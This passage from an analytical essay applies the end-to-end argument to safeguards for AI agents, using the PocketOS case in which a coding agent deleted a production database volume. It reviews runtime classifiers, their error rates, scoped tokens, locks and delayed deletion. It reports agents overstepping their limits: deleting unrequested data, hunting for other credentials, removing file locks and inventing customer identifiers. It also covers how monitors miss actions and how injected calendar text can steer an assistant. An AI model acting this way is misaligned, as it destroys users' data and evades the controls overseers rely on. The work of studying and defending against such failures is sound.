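PocketOS can instead be compared to the person in St. Louis. It was the only party that wanted anything done, and it cared about the state of its data rather than whether a request succeeded. On this view, the model, Cursor and Railway are all intermediaries.

Two recent papers support treating an agent this way. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that an authorised agent is the user's means of exercising a right the user already has, so websites should not treat it as an independent party asking for access. Gaurav Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, applies the end-to-end argument to networks in which agents delegate work to other agents. Software between the agents can test them and track their reputations,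 but it cannot guarantee that an answer is right. Only the endpoints, "ultimately the application and its human owners", can check the answer against the truth. In Mittal's example, one agent asks another to summarise some contract clauses and gets back a fluent but wrong summary, with no error message. Errors become more likely as the chain gets longer. If three agents in a row are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85).

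If the principal and the data are the ends, the only complete check is for PocketOS to see whether its database contains what it should. Anything Cursor or Railway does is a partial safeguard. This is the right standard for judging the outcome, since a perfectly executed request doesn't help a company that has lost its bookings. It is less helpful for deciding where to put a safeguard.

Stored data cannot check anything, so a program has to read it and report on it. For a Railway volume, that means relying on Railway, just as the person in St. Louis relied on the computer in Boston. In practice, then, the service has to act as the endpoint in place of the data.

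The principal is an imperfect endpoint too. PocketOS had no written description of how its database should look after a task in staging, so it had nothing to use as a checksum. Its staff would notice a missing database at once but might overlook a few altered bookings. A program also cannot compare an instruction with an action the way it compares two copies of a file, because the two are not supposed to be identical. Someone has to judge whether "delete this volume" is an acceptable way to "fix the credential mismatch." Principals also make mistakes. The Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume eleven days before the PocketOS incident had sent the command on purpose, so a check against the customer's instructions would have allowed it.

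An agent sometimes has more than one principal, and they may want different things. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the human user from the operator, the organisation that configures the agent and supplies its credentials. A user may ask for something that the operator forbids, and an operator may expose tools that a particular user has no right to use. PocketOS filled both roles, but someone using an airline's booking agent is only the user.

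The idea that an agent is merely its user's means also has a built-in limit. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* applies it only while the agent stays within the scope the user has authorised, and notes that the law of agency marks the point at which a delegate oversteps. At PocketOS the agent had already overstepped. The description of an agent as a faithful intermediary therefore fits best when the agent behaves well, which is when safeguards are least needed.

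### The agent as an endpoint that cannot restrain itself

In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) use the end-to-end argument to reach a different conclusion. Their main concern is agents that leak private data, and they ask whether the endpoint, which they take to be the agent itself, can prevent leaks completely on its own. If attackers can manipulate an agent, nobody can count on it to stop its own leaks. The control must therefore sit outside the agent, and they propose putting it in the network.

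Clark and Blumenthal worried about a similar case, in which spyware or other malicious software makes a user's computer act against the user's interests. They call this the most corrosive problem for the end-to-end argument, worse than any number of servers in the middle. One response is to move sensitive work to a trustworthy server, but a keystroke logger on the user's computer would defeat that. The token on PocketOS's disk created a comparable weakness, since any program that could read the token could act in PocketOS's name at Railway.

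Treating the agent as an untrustworthy endpoint explains why written rules were a weak safeguard at PocketOS, since they relied on the model to restrain itself. It also implies that a safeguard against the agent's mistakes should work whether or not the model follows instructions.

But this argument conflates the model with the runtime by calling both "the agent". The model proposed the deletion, and Cursor, the runtime, executed it. Cursor is an ordinary program, and its makers could have written it to refuse the command whatever text the model produced. Distrust of the model is therefore a reason to put the check outside the model, and the check can go in the runtime as long as the model cannot alter or bypass it. The case for moving the check further away depends on how likely the model is to do either.

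Moving the check also does not give it the information it needs. Tran and colleagues write that a central control observes every outbound flow and "leaves no part of the job to be completed elsewhere", which is too strong. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains text telling the assistant to send the user's salary information to an outside address. A check at the email service finds a valid token and an outside recipient. Without further information, it must either block all outside mail or let this message through. A guard in the runtime that tracks the source of each instruction could trace this one to the invitation, but it could not stop a message sent by another route. Surapani and colleagues conclude that "no single placement both sees the workflow and controls the boundary". Tran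 and colleagues do plan for checks on the context of each disclosure, but those checks still depend on someone supplying the context.

An agent also doesn't have to be trustworthy in every respect to be useful. Clark and Blumenthal point out that trust is specific to a role, so someone may rely on a router to forward packets without relying on it to keep them secret. Similarly, PocketOS could let an agent diagnose a credential problem and propose a repair without letting it decide whether to delete storage. This fits the approach of Surapani and colleagues, who work from the assumption that models are unreliable rather than malicious and treat a model's proposed call as one input to the decision about whether to allow it.

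### Splitting protection into functions

Each of these views identifies the right endpoints for part of the problem. Cursor and Railway could together determine whether a request had arrived twice. Only PocketOS could say whether it wanted a volume deleted, and the model should not decide what it is allowed to do. The end-to-end argument applies to the placement of one function at a time, so the difficulty comes from treating all of these as a single function called protection.

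Here, an endpoint is a party whose knowledge is needed to tell whether a system has performed a particular function correctly. The endpoints can therefore differ between functions, even within a single action. The table below applies this definition to eight functions. This division is a synthesis, as no single source contains all eight. For example, the seven requirements that Surapani and colleagues propose for authorising agents cover permission and cumulative limits but not undo.

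| Function | Question to answer | Knowledge needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the request | Does this action serve what the principal asked for? | The task, the standing rules and what the principal meant by them | The principal; the runtime has the written part |
| Permission | May this caller do this to this object? | The limits on the credential, and who owns the object | The principal chooses the limits; the service records them and the ownership |
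| Undo | Can anyone restore the earlier state, and until when? | Which copies exist and when they will be erased | The service, and anyone who keeps a separate copy |
| Suppressing duplicates | Is this a new request or a repeat? | Whether the sender intended one action or two, and which requests the service has already performed | The runtime has the intention; the service has the history |
| Checking current state | Do the facts behind the decision still hold? | The facts as they were at the decision, and as they are now | The runtime has the earlier facts; the service has the current ones |
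| Confirming completion | Did the change happen? | The record after the change | The service |
| Human confirmation | Does an informed person approve? | What the action will affect, and what that is worth | The service has the first; the principal has the second |
| Limits across services | Is the total still acceptable? | Every related action at every service, and the permitted total | The principal sets the total; often nobody has the full list of actions |

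Matching and permission are easy to confuse because both are yes-or-no checks made before the action. At PocketOS, the token permitted the deletion, but nobody had asked for it. Surapani and colleagues find the same gap in ordinary access tokens, where a permission such as "email.send" covers the operation but doesn't specify the task or the recipient. A narrower token permits fewer actions, but someone still has to judge whether a permitted action is wanted.

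Published security advisories show a similar split between approvals that don't match the action and approvals that are out of date. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined seventeen advisories from three agent products. In twelve, nothing relevant had changed since the approval, but it did not cover what the agent went on to do, so checking the latest facts would not have helped. In the other five, the facts on which the approval depended had changed, but the approval remained in force. Seventeen advisories cannot show how common either failure is, but both occur in deployed products.

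Undo is unusual among safeguards because it works without any information about why someone sent the request. Railway can keep a deleted volume for 48 hours without any information about the task, or even about whether the caller is a person or an agent. However, the service depends on someone else, usually the principal, to notice the mistake and ask for recovery before the time runs out.

Neither end alone has enough information to detect duplicate requests or changes in state. Suppose a bank receives two identical payment requests. The sender may have repeated one payment because the first reply went missing, or may want to pay twice. The bank's records show both requests but not what the sender intended, so the sender has to mark whether the second is a retry. Similarly, *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how a name that pointed to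 one code repository when a person gave approval may point to another by the time the agent acts. The paper's design therefore checks the service's own records again at the moment of the change. The runtime has to tell the service what state it relied on so that the service can compare it with the current state.

Zhu and Wang also require a matching receipt from the system that made the change as proof of completion, rather than accepting the agent's statement that it succeeded. This makes the service the endpoint for completion, but only for what its own records show. For example, a mail provider can confirm that it handed over a message, but only the recipient can confirm having acted on it.

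A person asked to confirm an action may be the right endpoint and still lack information needed to judge it. PocketOS knew what its production database was worth, but the command identified the volume only by a string beginning "3d2c42fb". Railway's records could have linked that string to the database. A useful confirmation request would have needed to give PocketOS that information and let it decide. It would also have needed an answer that the agent could not supply on its own, which is why Crane asks for approval through a separate channel such as a text message or email.

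Limits across services are the hardest to assign. Surapani and colleagues discuss this problem for information. An assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer things that none of the four reveals alone. The ten families of mechanism they reviewed address this at most partly, although they caution that this finding applies only to the sources they covered. Money raises a similar problem. An agent that may spend $500 at each of four shops can spend $2,000 in all, and each shop will see nothing wrong with its own purchase. The runtime can add up the purchases that pass through it but may miss those made by a second agent working for the same principal. If all the purchases go on one credit card, the card company can see the total, although it is neither the buyer nor the seller.

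## Checking an action against the user's request in the agent runtime

Checking an action against the user's request is the function best suited to the runtime, because the runtime holds the conversation. A variation on the PocketOS deletion illustrates the difference.

### Two identical deletion calls

A developer at a company like PocketOS might tell an agent, "We no longer need volume 3d2c42fb. Delete it." The agent would then send Railway a volumeDelete request containing the company's token and that identifier. If the developer instead wrote, "Staging can't log in to its database. Fix it," the agent could guess that deleting the volume would help and send a request that is identical byte for byte. The developer asked for the deletion only in the first case.

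Railway has to decide from the request and its own records, which are the same in both versions, so any rule it applies must give the same answer in both. If two in every hundred such calls are guesses, Railway can either let all hundred through or block them all, including the ninety-eight that customers intended. Delaying every deletion would reduce the harm from a wrong decision but would not make the decisions more accurate. A better rule or model at Railway would not help either, because only the runtime has the developer's message, which shows whether the developer asked for the deletion.

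*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that the right permission for an agent is "only known once the task is specified". A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, but an agent gets a new task with each message. If it is told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code, it needs only to reach that issue and write in the comment box. If the next message asks for a summary of the issue, it no longer needs to write. Nobody could have built these changing permissions into a token months earlier. The service therefore lacks the information to check an action against the user's request, just as the network in the 1984 file transfer example lacked the information to judge the result.

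Experiments support the example. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, wrote fifty scenarios in which the operation and its arguments stay the same and only the evidence of authorization changes. For instance, a refund is allowed while a delegation is active and forbidden after someone revokes it. Each scenario has two allowed and two forbidden versions, so a reviewer that ignores the evidence gets two of the four wrong. Two of the eight reviewers they tested, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 test cases correctly. Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content rather than authorization, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. The benchmark is easier than real work in one respect, because it gives the reviewer the relevant evidence, which a runtime has to find in a long conversation.

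While building an automatic check for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic tried a version that received only the agent's tool calls, which put it closer to the service's position. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this version missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic gave the check the users' messages too.

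### How a runtime check works

Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example of such a check. It works in five steps:

1. The model proposes a call by writing text that names a tool and its arguments.
2. The runtime parses the text to find out which action it would perform. A shell command is the hard case, because it may join several operations or run a script.
3. Fixed rules settle the simple cases. Claude Code allows searches, file reads and edits inside the project folder without further checks. It sets aside any rule of the user's that is broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
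4. A second model, the classifier, compares each remaining call with the conversation. A fast pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the calls it flags go to a slower pass, in which the classifier reasons before deciding.
5. The runtime executes the call or returns a refusal with a reason, so that the agent can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops and turns to the user.

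The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. It is instructed to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For the requested deletion, it would see a message naming the volume, but for the guessed one it would see only a complaint about a login. Anthropic lists two similar cases that the check should block. In one, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete the job whose name looks closest. In the other, an agent meets a login error and searches files for other tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did.

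OpenAI's equivalent for its Codex agent lets the agent work freely inside a restricted area called a sandbox, and a reviewing model examines only requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the proportions with 10,000 actions. Of these, 720 reach the reviewer, which approves 713 and denies seven. After four of the denials the agent finds another way to continue, and after three it stops to ask the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that the reviewer replaces the person who would otherwise approve the request and adds no permissions of its own. *Running Codex safely*, also from OpenAI, explains that the reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorized it sufficiently. Both products therefore check whether the user has consented to an action as well as whether it is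 dangerous.

### Instructions, fixed rules and classifiers

A developer can also tell the model what not to do. Such instructions help, but not reliably. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes a benchmark that uses 500 harmless tasks to measure how often agents do things nobody requested. Removing the sentence that stated the authorized scope raised the rate for Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agents had apparently relied on that sentence instead of inferring the limits from the task, so the protection depended on someone having written it.

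Whether a written prohibition stops an agent depends on the model. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions and had another model continue them in the user's place. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be locked, and some agents removed the lock. When the researchers explicitly prohibited this in the project's instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it entirely, but Kimi K3 did not.

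A fixed rule runs outside the model, so the model cannot override it. A rule against any command containing "volumeDelete" would have stopped the PocketOS call as the agent wrote it. It would also have stopped the requested deletion, because a rule that checks only the call uses no more information than Railway had. Rules work best when somebody can state the requirement in advance. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. AgentSpec, a small language for writing such rules, prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of code-agent cases. Agent-C, which enforces requirements about the order of steps, achieved perfect compliance on airline and retail tasks.

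Rules work less well when the danger is not in the command's text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested a rule-based checker called CARE, which examines a command's syntax, the files it names and where its parts came from, and passes unclear cases to a model. On 682 coding tasks with a built-in hazard, CARE reduced the share that ended in harm from 19.7% to 15.0%. On 102 tasks in which a project's own tool contained hidden destructive code, it barely helped, with 69.6% ending in harm compared with 71.6% without any check. It blocked only 2.0% of matching tasks whose tools were harmless.

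A classifier can judge an unforeseen action against an unforeseen request, but it makes more mistakes. *Parallax* (2026) tested a layered checker on 50 legitimate actions. Its fixed rules blocked none of them, but with a classifier applied to every type of action, the system blocked 18. Fourteen of those blocks came from a classifier trained to recognise malicious prompts, which mistook ordinary file and email operations for attacks. The result is evidence against using a classifier trained for a different task, more than against classifiers in general.

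More fundamentally, Christodorescu and colleagues object that a monitor that is right 99% of the time gives no guarantee, because an attacker can search for the remaining 1%. The average error rate is more informative about an agent making an honest mistake, since that agent isn't looking for the monitor's errors. But an agent that tries again after each refusal can still hit one of those errors by chance, which is a good reason for Anthropic's limit on refusals.

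### Published error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Number | Error measured | Fast pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

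The slower pass removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 200 calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. That is tolerable only because the agent can usually find another way to proceed.

The 17% figure comes closest to measuring the PocketOS problem, but it is based on only nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's description of the misses is more informative. In most of those it examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. One user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Only the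 runtime can compare an action with the user's request, because the comparison requires the conversation, but these errors show that having the conversation is not enough.

Vague requests make this much worse. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the action's target, reach or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8% of all changes were edits inside the project folder, which never went to the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it still missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases and do not claim to contradict Anthropic's figure.

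Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier and made auto mode the default for most of its individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test in which the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with artificial examples, improvements reduced the share it missed from 12% to 7%. OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped and approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. Unlike the test by Ji's team, these tests do not isolate vague requests, so the better figures are little evidence of how either product would handle "clean up the old ones". Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

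A high block rate can also hide a broken checker. Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to return its verdict with the relevant policy and evidence. In 117 to 124 of 160 cases, depending on the run, the software could not parse its answer. Each failure blocked the operation, so the checker would have looked excellent by a count of harmful actions prevented. Forcing the answer into a fixed format made every verdict readable, but some were wrong.

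### After a block: the "verifier tax"

Blocking a bad action protects the data but does not complete the user's task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured both outcomes for three designs on simulated customer-service work for an airline and a retailer. In the simplest design, a model proposes calls and the runtime executes them. In Triad, the same model also plans each step and then checks the proposed call for general correctness. Triad-Safety adds the company's written policy to the instructions for that check. After a rejection, the model can revise its call, but the third rejected attempt goes ahead anyway. This fallback was used in under 1.5% of the episodes that had a check.

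The study used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and ran 2,970 episodes. An episode was a success if the records ended in the right state, and a success was unsafe if the agent broke a rule on the way. Each cell below gives the percentage of successes, then the percentage of unsafe successes.

| Model and domain | No check | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 22.7 | 25.3 / 24.7 | 23.3 / 23.3 |
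| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 / 21.2 | 20.0 / 20.0 | 21.5 / 20.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 28.0 | 26.0 / 20.7 | 25.3 / 20.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 / 2.3 | 5.5 / 1.2 | 5.5 / 2.6 |

The checks hardly changed how often GPT-OSS-20B succeeded or how often it broke a rule in doing so. They helped GLM-4-9B somewhat on airline tasks, where safe successes rose from 0.7% to about 5%. They also multiplied the number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, by 2.0 to 2.8, which is the "tax" of the title.

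Allowing more turns helped less than one might expect. The main experiment allowed GPT-OSS-20B 15 turns and GLM-4-9B 30. When only tasks finished within 15 turns are counted, GLM-4-9B's airline success falls from 28.7% to 17.3% without a check, and from 25.3% to 20.7% with Triad-Safety. GPT-OSS-20B gained nothing after 15 turns. In a separate series of retail runs with limits from 10 to 80 turns, its success rose from 3.2% at 15 turns to 5.2% at 30 but no further, with almost no safe successes at any limit. The researchers conclude that the agents failed because they couldn't recover from a refusal, not because they ran out of turns. The retail series supports this only weakly, because GPT-OSS-20B had completed about 21% of retail tasks under the same 15-turn limit in the main experiment. The researchers attribute the difference to randomness in the simulated customer, but it seems too large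 for that.

The paper's best-known figure, that the check intercepted up to 94% of improper calls, is also hard to reconcile with its other results. Most violations in retail involved made-up identifiers. In one episode, a customer declined to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and gained access to an account. The audit found violations of this kind in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes, but Triad-Safety intervened only 157 times in 345 such episodes, so it must have missed most of them. Sah and colleagues propose rejecting any identifier that did not appear earlier in the session, a fixed rule that could do better here. The rule suits the runtime, which has the session's history, but it would not distinguish between the two deletion calls if the agent had read the volume's identifier in a file.

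*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, calls the verifier tax the most consequential finding among the studies it covers, but notes that the finding rests on this one study and needs replication. It may not carry over to stronger models. OpenAI reports that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of the denials it receives. The verifier tax study does establish that checking each step is not an end-to-end check, because a runtime can refuse many improper calls without producing the result the user wanted.

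### What the conversation leaves out

The runtime has what the user wrote, which is often less than what the user meant. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which cites PocketOS as a motivating case, tested agents on 69 operations tasks. Each task had 32 versions that differed only in how clearly the prompt specified the action, its target and its reach. Without an approval step, five combinations of agent and model acted on the wrong thing or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Unclear targets such as "the old one" caused most of the wrong-target errors. The agents were barely more hesitant when the prompt indicated that the action would affect a shared or production system. A runtime check could stop some of these actions, but if several volumes fit "the old one", the conversation doesn't show which one the user meant, so the check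 can only refuse the action or have the agent ask.

A runtime can also correctly judge that an action matches the request but misjudge its effect. Wu and colleagues describe the reverse of the two deletion calls. A user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes the standard command, "make clean && make". In one project this deletes only the build folder. In another, whose configuration file defines "clean" differently, it deletes the source code and its history. The request and the command are the same in both projects, so a check that uses only those can't tell the two cases apart.

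Their remedy, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the project with the network switched off. It then gives a model a short report of what changed, and the runtime keeps or discards the result. On the tasks with hidden destructive code, replacing Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 62.7% to 6.9%. When the same model had to predict the effects from the command and its files, it prevented as much harm but blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions, compared with 1.0% when it was given the observed effects.

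Caper cannot rehearse a call to an outside service in this way, because nothing on the user's machine can roll back a deletion at Railway. With the network off, the report would show an attempt to contact Railway but not what the volume held. Anthropic has begun to supply some missing facts for local work. For example, its classifier now receives the project's current state before a command that could discard unsaved code changes. The equivalent for a Railway volume would be the name of its environment and the date of its last backup. Railway has those records, and a runtime would have to request them before it could reliably tell production from staging. Bensalem and colleagues argue that this division is unavoidable, because the user's intent and the state of the world become known at different stages. They accept that one program could gather both, but it would then be performing two checks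 with different information.

### Calls the check never receives

A runtime check also covers only the calls that the runtime sends to it. In the test by Ji's team, edits inside the project folder were not checked, and an agent that could not find the expected command often changed the underlying file instead. Codex likewise does not send actions inside the sandbox to its reviewer. Users can turn the check off, and in June 2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Other programs with the same token can bypass the runtime.

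Each runtime's makers also have to build their own check, and the checks differ. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports substantially more unrequested actions from Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI than from OpenHands, which asks before continuing. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave all four the same instruction to tidy up a project. Each kept a different set of files, and three destroyed an old settings file. To Railway, all four are callers with valid tokens. OpenAI has published the source code of its reviewer, so other runtimes could in principle share it, as Kerberos applications came to share their guard against replay. But a service still could not tell whether a given caller had used it.

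### Sending the conversation to the service

The runtime could attach the developer's message to the deletion request, which would distinguish the two otherwise identical calls. A model at Railway could then compare the message with the action. Current models can do this, since the reviewers that judged every case correctly for Jing's team did much the same thing. But that benchmark was built so that the evidence was always true. At Railway, whoever holds the token would write the attachment, so someone who stole the token could attach a made-up instruction.

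An honest runtime could also pass on a false account if it let the model write the explanation. At PocketOS, the model might have reported that the deletion was part of the repair the user wanted. In its own runtime, Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve a bad call. The classifier did worse in tests that included the agent's messages and tool results. The risk grows when one agent delegates work to another, because the delegating agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message and "tasks look fully authorized". Anthropic therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while it is still possible to see that an agent chose it. An outside service receives only what the last sender passes on.

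The runtime could send the user's exact words with a digital signature. The signature would prove which runtime sent them, but not that a person typed them or that the runtime included any later message changing the order. Railway would have to trust Cursor and every other runtime maker whose signature it accepted. In Clark and Blumenthal's terms, that is a decision about whom to trust. A bank might reasonably decide to trust the runtime of one large customer whose software it has inspected, but the decision is much harder for a service open to anyone. Customers may also object to sending a cloud host conversations that contain passwords or business plans.

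A more modest arrangement would avoid most of the trust problem, although none of these studies tests it. The runtime could label a call as a step that the agent chose and the user did not name, and the service could then hold the deletion for longer. If that label were false, it would only delay the sender's own request. A label marking the deletion as requested by the user should not remove any of the service's usual protections, because a thief or a mistaken agent would send that label.

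## Permission limits, delayed deletion and recovery at the service

Once the runtime has sent a deletion call, only the service can delay it. This is part of a strong general case for putting safeguards at the service. An agent, a deployment script, a person using a dashboard and a thief with a stolen token all reach a Railway volume through Railway's software, so a rule enforced there also covers callers whose runtimes have no checks. The service also still has the old state when a change arrives, and can keep it by not erasing it.

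A runtime could try to provide undo by copying a volume before asking Railway to delete it. It would have to download the whole database, would miss anything customers wrote between the copy and the deletion, and would not protect against deletions requested by other programs. Saltzer and colleagues did not discuss undo, but their reasoning applies because the runtime's copy is an incomplete version of a function that the service can perform completely. The reverse was true of checking an action against the user's request, which the runtime could do more completely than the service. The customer can also keep a backup, but it lacks anything written since it was made, and the last one at PocketOS was three months old.

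### Scoped tokens and isolation

A scoped token works only for certain objects or operations. The service rejects any other request, regardless of what the model proposed or how the runtime is built. Railway's account, workspace and project tokens limit where a caller can act but not what it can do there, and a narrower token helps only if someone chooses it. Abdelwahab also lists a fourth kind of access, OAuth, a standard that lets users grant another company's app chosen permissions without giving it their password.

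Railway now steers agents towards a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The customer logs in through a browser and picks the workspaces and projects the agent may use. The resulting token is short-lived and not left on disk. According to Abdelwahab, the server offers only predefined tools. An agent can still misuse those tools, so this limit does not support his conclusion that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

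Railway's own assistant also works from a fixed set of tools, and Abdelwahab says it stages all destructive operations for the user to review. *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* (denseflux, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which denseflux asked the assistant to install LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different AI models, next to a live application. By this account, the assistant created a new database for LiteLLM but entered the production database in LiteLLM's settings, and the production data was overwritten. Creating a database and filling in a setting were both part of the task, and neither looks destructive. The thread does not show whether denseflux had a chance to review the setting first.

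Scopes depend on the service keeping its customers' resources apart. Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026), in *ANI-Gamut*, tested how much this separation matters when agents configure a network. They emulated about 25 network devices carrying some ten kinds of service for many tenants, the customers who share the equipment. One model attempted the same tasks through different interfaces:

- an unrestricted command line;
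- a command line limited to configuration commands, with a snapshot for rolling back;
- the same limited command line with a list of forbidden destructive commands;
- typed requests for a whole service, which software validates and rolls back if they fail.

After each run, a separate program checked whether the preexisting services still worked. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that more structured interfaces would cause less damage to these services.

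When the agent had to add, move and remove sites for a live tenant, it failed in all six attempts with the unrestricted command line and succeeded in all six with typed requests. No run damaged another tenant's service through any interface, even when the researchers injected faults. They credit this to the separate routing tables the network keeps for each tenant, and to the agents' tendency to give up rather than break something.

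This is weak evidence that the damage rate is low. If *n* runs produce no damage, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. That is 15% for the largest groups, which had 20 runs, and about 3% if all 88 runs are pooled. The researchers' standard for deployment is about one in 100,000. They also never repeated the tasks on a network without isolation, so isolation is a plausible but not directly tested explanation for the lack of damage. They expect agents to do damage where tenants share something that isolation does not cover, such as a set of firewall rules.

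PocketOS needed a boundary between its own staging and production systems. Railway's environments provide one, but an account-wide token works on both sides of it. Isolating Railway's customers from one another would not have helped, because PocketOS's agent harmed no other customer.

### Deletion locks

A deletion lock is a setting on an object that prevents the service from deleting it until somebody removes the lock. Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds both offer them. Unlike a scope, which belongs to a token, a lock belongs to the object and applies to every caller. A lock on the PocketOS production volume would have made the agent's call fail even though the agent's token covered the whole account.

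The agent could then have sent a second call to remove the lock. In Lim and Neo's tests, some agents removed the lock on a file they had to edit, which suggests this is a real risk. A lock is a much stronger safeguard if removing it requires a credential the agent does not have. By default, Microsoft's Azure lets only owners and access administrators remove locks, which helps as long as the agent isn't using an owner's credentials.

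Railway's Guardrails feature lets administrators disable certain actions for other members of a workspace. When Abdelwahab described it in April 2026, its two policies restricted public domains and public network connections, and neither covered deletion.

Locks also do little for someone who is confidently wrong. antjanlaban lost a production database through the same API call eleven days before PocketOS did. Two volumes were attached at the same location, which kept the database from starting. Deleting one was a reasonable repair, but antjanlaban deleted the wrong one. Someone that sure of the choice would probably have unlocked the volume first. A lock on deletion also does not stop a program from overwriting the volume's contents, which is how denseflux lost data.

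### Delayed deletion

Delayed deletion, often called soft deletion, accepts the request but postpones the part that cannot be undone. It has four steps:

1. The service marks the object as deleted and records when it will erase it.
2. It hides the object, so that programs can no longer use it.
3. It waits for a fixed period, the undo window.
4. It purges the object, erasing the data for good.

To undo the deletion during the wait, the service removes the mark and makes the object available again. It does not have to copy anything back, and the data is exactly as it was at the moment of deletion.

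Hiding the object while its data still exists is useful because the disruption is usually how the owner finds out about the deletion. If the service left a volume in normal use until the purge, nobody would notice a problem until the data was gone, unless the service also sent a warning.

Railway's dashboard delays the deletion of volumes and whole projects by 48 hours. By 29 April, five days after the PocketOS deletion, Railway had extended this delay to deletions requested through the API. It also began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups. Abdelwahab describes the policy as slowing down destructive actions and making recoverable ones fast.

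The change covers scripts and people as well as agents. antjanlaban noticed the mistake soon enough to ask Railway for help, and could probably have recovered the right volume alone if the change had been in place two weeks earlier. Abdelwahab's claim that the PocketOS problem "can't happen moving forward" is fair for a deletion that somebody notices within two days.

Some deletions should not wait, for example when a company has promised to erase a customer's records promptly or has stored a password by mistake. A service can offer immediate erasure for these cases, but immediate erasure needs a separate permission, as removing a lock does. If the token for ordinary deletion also allowed it, an agent could skip the recovery window, which would then protect only against callers that don't choose to skip it. Keeping deleted data also takes up storage, so services have a reason to keep the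 window short.

### How long the window should be

Whether an undo window works depends on how quickly somebody discovers the mistake. Suppose that an undiscovered mistake has the same chance of coming to light in every hour, however long it has already gone unnoticed. The time to discovery then follows an exponential distribution. If its mean is *m* and the window lasts *W*, the share of mistakes found too late is

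e^(−*W*/*m*).

With a 48-hour window and a mean of 12 hours, this is e^(−4), or about 2%. With a mean of 72 hours, it is e^(−0.67), or about 51%. The same formula gives the other values here:

| Mean time to discovery | Found too late, 48-hour window | 7-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 72 hours | 51% | 10% | under 0.01% |
| 30 days | 94% | 79% | 37% |

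To keep the share of mistakes found too late to 1%, a service needs a recovery window about 4.6 times as long as the average time people take to find a mistake. That is 55 hours if the average is 12 hours, and about two weeks if it is 72 hours.

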